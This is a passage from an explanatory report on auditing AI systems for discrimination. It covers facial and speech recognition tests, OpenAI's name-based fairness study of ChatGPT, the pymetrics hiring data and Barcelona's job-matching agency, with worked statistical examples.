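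The campaign group Global Witness ran similar tests outside the US and reported that 96% of people shown an advert for mechanics were men and 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses were women. Unlike the Domino's and Instacart pair, these adverts are for different occupations, so the results do not rule out the qualifications defence. Even so, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, according to the broadcaster KVIA. In October 2025 France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination, but Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

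### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known outside test of a commercial AI service is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to three services that classify faces by gender. All three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, which retested the same companies and added two others.

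| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies improved greatly, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not been measured the first time, had error rates like those the named companies started with. This suggests that publicity helped, though Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company that knew the test could have tuned its product to it.

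Nobody can now repeat the original comparison in full. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that predicted gender. The old error rates therefore can't be used to judge what either company sells today. They are also weak evidence about the systems police use, which have the different task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

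### Speech recognition

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They used the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

The speech recognition systems averaged 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap remained when the researchers compared identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not fully explain it. The systems seemed to have trouble with the sound of the speech itself. But most of the Black speakers came from the eastern US and the white speakers from California, so regional accents may account for some of the difference.

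These companies have since replaced the software, so the 2020 figures do not measure the current gap. Researchers were still discussing the problem in 2025, when Raman and colleagues used errors with African American Vernacular English as a main example.

### Facial recognition in police use

Police use face matching in two ways. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. In retrospective searches, an officer uses software to compare a picture, perhaps from a shop's camera, with a database of stored photographs. Both systems calculate a similarity score and report a possible match if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

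The US standards agency NIST runs laboratory tests on face-matching algorithms that companies submit. NIST found that false match rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred, according to *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software. NIST's newest results still show gaps, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

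Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested facial recognition systems that British police use. In a 2025 report on the search tool for the national police database, it measured how often searches for people not in the database still returned a match. At one of the lower thresholds, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, a figure also reported in CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026).

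A false match does harm only if somebody acts on it. In November 2026 Britain's police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that matches were leads, not evidence, and that a few officers had relied on them too heavily. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings, which also include blurred pictures and ones with several faces. A test with clear photographs would miss such errors.

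Results from live use can look much better. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that cameras in a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. The trial led directly to no arrests. One false match in 500,000 is a rate of 0.2 per 100,000, but a single error is too few to establish whether the system is equally accurate for every group. Suppose 50,000 of the faces belonged to Black passengers and the one false match was of somebody else. Zero errors in 50,000 scans would still be compatible with a true false match rate for Black passengers of up to about 6 per 100,000, 30 times the overall rate.

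Police also cannot count the wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise, since nobody knows that they walked past. To measure how often this happens, the National Physical Laboratory added volunteers to the watchlist for a 2023 study and had them walk past police cameras. At the recommended threshold, the system recognised 89% of them, with no statistically significant difference between groups. At lower thresholds, which the police could choose to use, it produced more false matches for Black people than for other groups.

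### What an outsider cannot see

Outside tests are usually small because they are expensive. The 2021 advertising study took months and cost nearly $5,000, and the 2019 study cost more than $8,500. Realistic inputs are also hard to get. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) note that privacy law protects job applications and patient records, and that public benchmarks may not resemble them.

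A platform's rules can also limit what researchers test. Meta requires advertisers to label housing adverts, and researchers who left the label off to run one without the system would have risked a ban. The 2025 study therefore used adverts for golf and hair products.

Some services return only a ranking. If women rank lower, an outsider has to work out whether the cause is their sex or a relevant difference in experience. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that controls for visible qualifications and checks whether sex is still related to rank. The test cannot account for qualifications the auditor does not see.

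The largest gap is that the advertising studies counted who saw a vacancy but did not track who applied or was hired. The harm was small if women who missed the Domino's advert found the vacancy on another site, but if most applicants came through Facebook, the skew could have determined who got hired.

### Companies that answer auditors differently

A company that recognises an auditor's queries could answer them more fairly than it answers its customers' queries. A company could also pass a test with one model and then switch to another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, considered a company that changes its model after an audit but keeps the same answers on every case the auditor checked. They proved that more queries reduce how much the company can discriminate, but that it can still discriminate unless the auditor checks nearly every case that matters.

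Several auditors can pool their results to cover more people. Hospitals or employers, for example, could each query a model with their own records and share only the totals. Biswas and colleagues show that pooling gives a better estimate when everyone is honest, but that a single participant working for the company can make an unfair model look fair. They propose giving less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent over time. If the pooled queries come from real users, the company also has difficulty telling them apart from ordinary traffic.

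Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit queries, since a competitor could copy the model by sending enough of them. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) find a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

These results concern what a company could do, and are not evidence that Meta or any other company has done it. But they make an audit that finds no discrimination less conclusive than one that finds some, because a company has an obvious motive to hide discrimination from an auditor and little reason to fake it.

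### What different kinds of access allow

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than query a model. They distinguished black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information about how a company built and uses the model.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can conclude |
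|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Outputs for chosen inputs | The service treated these cases differently at the time of the test |
| Model internals | Weights and internal calculations | How the model produces a gap, and which untested inputs may cause failures |
| Documents and records | Training data, code, internal tests, details of use | What the company knew, and how it uses the model on real people |

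An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a problem exists but not that there are no others. Access to the model's internals makes the search more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether unwanted behaviour returns, as gender bias did when Orgad and colleagues replaced a debiased model's final layer. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could allow this work without handing over a copy of the model, for instance through a secure interface.

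An auditor with full access to a model still would not know which cut-off an employer uses or how often recruiters overrule the scores. Those facts are in the organisation's records, which an auditor may be able to obtain through a data agreement. A weakness of these records is that the organisation being audited usually supplies them. The official reviewer of Meta's housing adverts, for example, checks the arithmetic on totals supplied by Meta, but does not run test adverts or see the underlying data. Imana and colleagues could buy adverts but could not see Meta's target. An auditor who could buy adverts and see the target could check whether Meta's reported figures match what its system delivers.

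## Chatbot conversations analysed by the provider

Outsiders can send a chatbot invented questions, but only the company that runs it knows what its users really ask. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) looked for bias in ChatGPT by analysing 1.1 million real requests and comparing the replies it would give to users with different names.

First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns third parties, such as job applicants whom a system ranks, but people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Eloundou and colleagues mixed real chats with an equal number of the hypothetical decision prompts that Anthropic had used to test Claude 2, and a clustering program separated the two almost perfectly. Some of the separation may be due to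 the uniform style of the decision prompts, which come from only 70 scenarios. Even so, results from hiring experiments may not apply to ordinary chat.

### Why chat resists the usual measures

Selection rates and error rates can only be calculated from countable decisions. When a person asks a chatbot for a story or a cover letter, the reply is text, and two replies can differ in tone, detail or content without either being a rejection.

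The provider also seldom knows the user's sex or race. A name can suggest either, but in 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. It could get the name from Memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes.

The same request can produce different replies each time. One user asked ChatGPT for "5" project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix depended on which of two names the user had. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the mix became the same for both names. A single pair of replies is therefore very weak evidence of bias.

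The later effect on the user is the hardest part to measure, because a chat log does not record whether a student who was given education projects lost interest in engineering.

### How OpenAI compared the replies

Eloundou and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected English messages that paying ChatGPT users had sent between late 2023 and January 2024. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply could have changed what the user wrote next.
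2. A language model sorted the messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. These tasks covered about a third of all messages, so the researchers also analysed a random sample of all chats.
3. They had six OpenAI models answer the messages again under different user names. The names suggested two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).
4. GPT-4o then acted as the rater. It read two replies to the same message and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. It rated each pair twice, with the order reversed, because language models often favour an answer for its position.
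5. The researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of forward ones.
6. They compared a sample of the model's ratings with people's ratings.

The researchers did not show the rater which reply went with which name. In early trials they did, and the rater labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the names.

The subtraction removes pairs that look stereotyped by chance. Suppose ChatGPT gives education projects to 60% of women and 50% of men who send the "ECE" request, and engineering projects to the rest. If the researchers pair the replies at random:

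forward (woman gets education, man gets engineering) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

reverse (woman gets engineering, man gets education) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

net rate = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

The net rate is the difference between 60% and 50%. In general, if *p* and *q* are the shares of women and men who get the education reply, the net rate is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*. If ChatGPT treats both groups alike, the net rate is zero, even if many individual pairs look sexist.

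Without a correction of this kind, ordinary variation can look like discrimination. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain decisions about people who differed only in a demographic detail such as a name. Paired explanations differed in length by an average of 30 words, and all eight measures of difference were significantly above zero. But these were absolute differences, so random variation alone would push them above zero, as it may have in Lukk's money-sharing task. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much of the variation is unrelated to group membership. Veldanda also reports signed differences between groups, which are better evidence of bias.

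### Results for the 2024 models

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. They tested GPT-4o-mini and had GPT-4o rate its replies on accuracy, clarity, tone and six other qualities.

On the random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, which leave more choices to the model. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task.

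The researchers also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for preferred replies. Across 19 kinds of request, chosen partly because they showed bias, the models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage. One user had asked "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini told "Melissa" that it was a ratio of adults to infants, and told "Anthony" that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

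Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when ChatGPT received the name through Memory as when it received it through Custom Instructions. This may be because ChatGPT's hidden instructions described a Custom Instructions profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests. Outsiders could copy the Custom Instructions set-up but not Memory, so their tests would probably have underestimated the bias.

The researchers also had GPT-4o look for differences that were not necessarily harmful. It picked the reply to the female name as the one with simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it picked the reply to the female name as the one more likely to use female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of pairs. Gaps this small are statistically significant with tens of thousands of pairs, but human readers might not notice them.

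### Agreement between the model and human raters

A language model can rate far more chats than people can, but its ratings are useful only if they match what people consider harmful. The researchers recruited a total of 454 people from English-speaking countries, with about 40 judging each pair of replies for stereotypes. The table compares their average ratings with GPT-4o's.

| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
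|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed strongly with human ratings for gender and weakly for Hispanic names. In one pair of responses to "Who is the fastest man alive?", a model named the comic-book hero the Flash for "Holly" and the Jamaican sprinter Usain Bolt for "Khadijah". GPT-4o rated this as a clear racial stereotype, at 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the human average was −0.04.

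GPT-4o generally found less racial stereotyping than gender stereotyping, but this may be partly because GPT-4o judges racial stereotyping poorly. Llama 3.1 405B's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings on the Hispanic and White pairs, twice GPT-4o's. There were only 43 such pairs, so the comparison is imprecise.

The correlations may also overstate how well GPT-4o would agree with people on ordinary chats, because the researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of ratings, while most ordinary pairs are rated close to zero.

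The subtraction cancels out false alarms that are equally likely in either direction, but it does not correct for missed stereotypes. If GPT-4o missed half of the stereotypes that people would recognise, the true net rate would be double the reported one.

### From a rate to a number of people

A rate below 0.1% sounds negligible, but a popular chatbot produces a great many replies. If it sent 100 million a day and the net rate was 0.05%, the calculation would be:

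100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000 replies a day

This figure is not a count of people harmed, because the researchers created the pairs for comparison and a real user sees only one reply. If the chatbot knows the user's name in only 15% of chats, the figure falls to 7,500. It also assumes that the rate for first messages in English from paying subscribers applies to every reply.

It is also not always clear who is worse off. When asked "RRSO is what", a model told "Stephanie" about an operation that lowers the risk of cancer by removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes. It gave "Robert" three other guesses, such as "Regional Radiation Safety Officer". People rated the pair of answers as a harmful stereotype, but Robert would have got the less useful answer if he was asking about the operation.

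On the other hand, small rates add up for someone who uses a chatbot often. If each reply independently had a 0.05% chance of containing a stereotype because of the user's name, a person who received 1,000 replies would have a 39% chance of getting at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The user would probably not notice, because she would never see the reply a man would have received. Whether one such reply does any harm is a separate question, and Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

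Measuring those effects would require following users over time, which some researchers already do for other questions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which people talked to ChatGPT over many days, with different voices and topics. *Tailored to you* (2026) compares personalised and non-personalised chatbots over repeated sessions. A similar experiment could test whether stereotyped career advice changes what people apply for.

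### Dialect, topic and other cues

As in hiring tests, swapping names cannot reveal bias triggered by the rest of the text. A chatbot that gives poor answers to questions written in a particular dialect, or on topics that one group asks about more often, will give equally poor answers whichever name is used.

Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 answered less accurately when a user profile suggested limited English or less education. Dialect can affect more than job recommendations. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models made harsher criminal judgments about speakers of African American English. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) point out in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* that the same models' explicit statements about African Americans were positive.

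These cues are harder to test than names. A researcher can rewrite a message in another dialect, but the new version may differ slightly in meaning. Topics cannot be swapped in the same way, because a question about childcare and one about car repair have different correct answers.

According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, OpenAI tested for political bias by writing about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic framed from five ideological perspectives. These prompts can show whether a chatbot responds differently to a slanted question, but they are not a sample of real chats.

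### Measurements since 2024

OpenAI has turned its fairness study into a shorter test for new models. In each conversation, the user gives a name ("Hi, I'm Ashley") and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test has more than 600 prompts, and GPT-4o still rates the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes scores for four models, where lower is better:

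| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 to be on a par with the earlier models, so the scores do not show steady progress.

A score of 0.0112 also does not mean that bias has risen to 1.1% from below 0.1% in 2024. OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias, and it divides the result by ten because it considers them about ten times harder than normal use. This is a rough adjustment that does not measure bias in real chats. The test would also miss bias that a newer model may show on other prompts.

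OpenAI has also used real conversations to measure other risks. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent chats without identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 replies. OpenAI warns that users' requests change over time and that it cannot fully recreate the original context. The estimate does not compare groups of users, but OpenAI could make that comparison by repeating the exercise with different user names.

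Outside researchers have mostly used invented messages. Wang and colleagues had three small open models answer emails to a library from senders whose names suggested different sexes and races. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to predict the sender's sex or race from the words of the reply. The classifiers could not reliably predict race, and they predicted sex for only one model in one setting, because of a salutation. Since the classifiers used only word use, they could have missed a difference in accuracy. An earlier audit of human librarians found less complete and less courteous replies to African American and Arab-sounding names.

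Other researchers simulate the user as well. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), chat assistants help simulated travellers. In one analysis, 24 of 33 failures occurred in all six versions of the task, whichever traveller was asking. Those 24 failures are evidence that the assistants made mistakes, but not that they treated some users worse.

### Privacy and outside checks

Chat logs may contain medical problems, family quarrels and confidential work, so a provider cannot simply publish them. Eloundou and colleagues removed personal details from the private chats and analysed them with a language model, GPT-4o, to limit how many people saw them. They published only totals and general descriptions. For the human ratings, they used messages from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. This protected ChatGPT's users, but the researchers did not check GPT-4o's ratings of the private chats against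 human ratings.

The privacy constraint also prevents outsiders from reproducing the results. They can apply the same method to public chats, using the instructions OpenAI published for imitating ChatGPT with a name in its Custom Instructions, but they cannot check how OpenAI sampled and filtered its logs or whether the rate on private chats was below 0.1%. OpenAI built the chatbot, held the data, supplied the rater and decided what to publish, and it has a commercial interest in a low rate.

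An independent auditor could rerun the analysis inside the company's systems and publish only the totals. The auditor could also choose the rater and have a few people, bound by confidentiality, check the rater's judgements on a sample of private chats.

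## Decision records from employers and public agencies

Hiring and benefits decisions are easier to count than chatbot replies, because most end in a yes or a no. Employers, software vendors and public agencies keep records of these decisions, and anyone with access can work out how often each group succeeded. The records cover real applicants, and the results reflect the organisation's own cut-offs, filters and staff.

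Records may also cover several stages of a decision. An applicant may pass a software screen but not make a recruiter's shortlist. Counts of applicants by group at each stage let an auditor find where a group is disproportionately rejected.

### Checking whether chance explains a gap

An impact ratio does not reflect how many people applied. The accounting firm selected 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.75. If it had selected 12 of 20 from group A and 9 of 20 from group B, the ratio would also have been 0.75, but selecting one more applicant from group B would have raised it to 0.83.

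Auditors therefore combine the ratio with the two-proportion *z*-test that Imana and colleagues used on the audiences of job adverts, with selection rates in place of the shares of women. The accounting firm selected 52.5% of all its applicants, so:

*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.12

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the employer treated both groups alike. The result is above 1.96, so the gap is statistically significant. With 20 applicants in each group, *z* is only 0.95.

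In very large samples, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. If 50,000 people from each group apply and the employer selects 60% of one group and 59% of the other, *z* is 3.2, although the ratio is 0.98. A common US standard is therefore to find adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real hiring records. It uses data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

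Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. The screening worked as follows:

1. The employer chose at least 50 current employees in the role, and pymetrics used their game results as examples of success.
2. For contrast, pymetrics used the results of random people in its database.
3. It trained a model to tell the two sets apart.
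4. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1.
5. Applicants above 0.5 received a "recommend" and those below it a "do not recommend".
6. The employer decided whom to interview.

On average, 41.8% of applications ended in "do not recommend". The researchers treated this as a rejection because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications and no recruiter could read them all. But they did not have the employers' final decisions, and some employers saw more detailed grades than yes or no.

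The games do not ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model before an employer uses it, so there was reason to expect small racial gaps. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact.

### Pooled results and single positions

With all positions combined, the results pass the four-fifths rule:

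| Group | Share recommended | Ratio to White rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's results in the same way and found no gap that called for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues object that US guidelines apply the rule to one job at a time. They therefore tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had stated their race:

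| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some significant gaps by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results by p-value, lowest first, and applies a stricter limit near the top of the list. With 772 tests, the limit is 0.05/772, or about 0.00006, for the first result and 100 times that for the hundredth. The method aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags, or about four of the 82.

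The 25.87% is a share of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, incorrectly gives it as a share of Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions is 30.70%.

If the models had recommended everyone at the rate of the most successful group in these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Dividing each total by that group's number of applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) puts the Asian total first, which is larger because far more Asian people applied.

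An invented example shows how pooled results can hide gaps of this size. Suppose an employer fills two jobs:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.78 for Y |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 for X |
| Both jobs | 200 of 300 (67%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.90 for Y |

Job 1 fails the ratio test for group Y and job 2 fails it for group X, and both gaps are statistically significant. When the two jobs are combined, the ratio is 0.90 and *z* is 1.69, so they pass both the ratio test and the significance test.

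In this example, two opposite gaps partly cancel out. In the pymetrics results, it is more likely that the positions with large gaps were a minority and the rest diluted them. Cancellation is probably not the main explanation there, since only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants. Combining similar jobs can have the same effect. Across all computing and mathematical positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

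Pooling can also create a gap that no single job has. A group's pooled rate is a weighted average:

pooled rate = sum over jobs of (share of the group's applications that go to the job × the group's selection rate in that job)

Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants from both group X and group Y for one job, and 20% from both for another. If two thirds of X's applicants apply for the first job and the rest for the second, while Y's applicants do the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 60% for X and 40% for Y, a ratio of 0.67. The whole gap comes from which job people applied for, since the employer selects both groups at the same rate within each job.

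A drawback of testing positions separately is that each test covers fewer people. The highest rate among several small groups is also partly due to luck, so comparing the other groups with that one slightly exaggerates the gaps. Separate tests are still useful because people apply for particular jobs, and a vendor's good average across 156 employers does not help someone who applies for one of the 82 positions.

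It is unclear why gaps remained after pymetrics had constrained its models. Applicants may have played the games differently from the people whose data was used to check the models. In that case, a model could pass the check before launch and still produce gaps in use.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

If many employers use the same vendor, its software may reject the same person at all of them. Raman and colleagues wanted auditors to look for this across employers. The pymetrics data made that possible because each applicant had a single identification number.

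Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people whom every position rejected with the share expected if each position decided independently. If an applicant tries *k* positions with rejection rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, then:

chance of rejection everywhere = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, but this was only about 21 of 522 people. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate in their calculation and found that repeated rejection was more common than expected for every number of applications.

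The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used. Anyone who applied to two companies sharing a model would get the same score from both, but very few people did so. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore count against an applicant throughout that period.

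However, an applicant can be rejected repeatedly even when employers do not share a vendor. Applicants differ in ability, and ten careful employers deciding independently might all reject the same weak candidate. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, and they acknowledge that this affects their finding.

They tried to support it with data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applicants, in which the share of applicants who got no reply from any company was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary differences between people.

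The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets someone into the pool that a recruiter considers, so getting an interview would take more applications.

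### The terms of access

Researchers can rarely study records like these because companies have little reason to share them. The agreement with pymetrics gave the company 30 days to review a draft. The company could demand the removal only of its confidential information and could not block publication. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the paper mention those efforts.

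The researchers could not share the data with anyone else. Their access ended on December 31, 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Anyone who wants to check the results against the raw data needs new permission from the company, which now belongs to the hiring firm Harver.

A vendor that volunteers its data may have fewer problems than one that refuses, so results from its data may not apply to other hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring data access for researchers, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

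### A public employment agency in Barcelona

The pymetrics data stop at the software's recommendation. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines a longer process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for local employers. The records contain about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst chooses keywords and filters, then uses them to search a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

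Men and women were hired at similar rates overall. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions, so the count of people hired may be incomplete.

The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
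|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women fell below the four-fifths threshold for mid-salary and full-time jobs, but there was no gap against them for part-time and low-paid jobs. Shortlisting also reinforced existing divisions between occupations. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

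The salary comparison must have left out many pairings, because men's overall shortlisting rate (11.89%) was higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. The same person can also appear in many pairings, which makes the results look more statistically significant than they are. The records don't include candidates' skills or experience, and differences in these may explain part of the gap.

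Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, which sells audits, and used the company's method. The paper recommends that organisations continuously monitor their systems with help from independent evaluators, work that Eticas.ai could be paid to do. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the case for monitoring also rests on how much the results changed.

### Change over time

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people competed for each vacancy.

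A gap in percentage points shrinks when both groups' rates fall by the same proportion. If both rates had halved, the gap would have dropped to about 3.2 points with no change in the impact ratio. The gap dropped further than that, so women gained ground relative to men. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor would have found adverse impact in 2017 but not in 2022, even though the agency has no record of retraining the software or trying to correct the gap.

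The ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs combines all five years, so it may reflect a gap that had largely disappeared by 2022, or one that persisted in those jobs while other gaps closed.

### What vendors and their clients do not know

Barcelona Activa did not know how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. The vendor kept confidential from both the agency and the auditor its matching logic, the weights it gave to different information and any fairness tests it had run. The agency could not have checked whether the platform ranked women lower, although the shortlists went out under the agency's name.

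The agency's records had gaps as well. Nobody logged the keywords analysts typed or the filters they used, even though TalentClue allowed filtering by sex and age. Nobody recorded which profiles a search left out or why analysts rejected someone. Even if TalentClue had disclosed everything, the auditor could not have reconstructed any of the searches.

The vendor, pymetrics, had the scores for every employer but did not supply data on whom they hired. Each employer knew whom it had hired but could not see that other employers' models were rejecting the same people. An auditor would need records from both the vendor and its client. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to such information a condition of buying the software.

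### Fraud checks on Dutch students

Public agencies also use scoring systems to decide whom to investigate. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO looked for students who claimed the grant for living away from their parents but did not live at the address they gave. A simple set of rules gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. Staff then reviewed the list of scores by hand and chose whom to check, often with a home visit.

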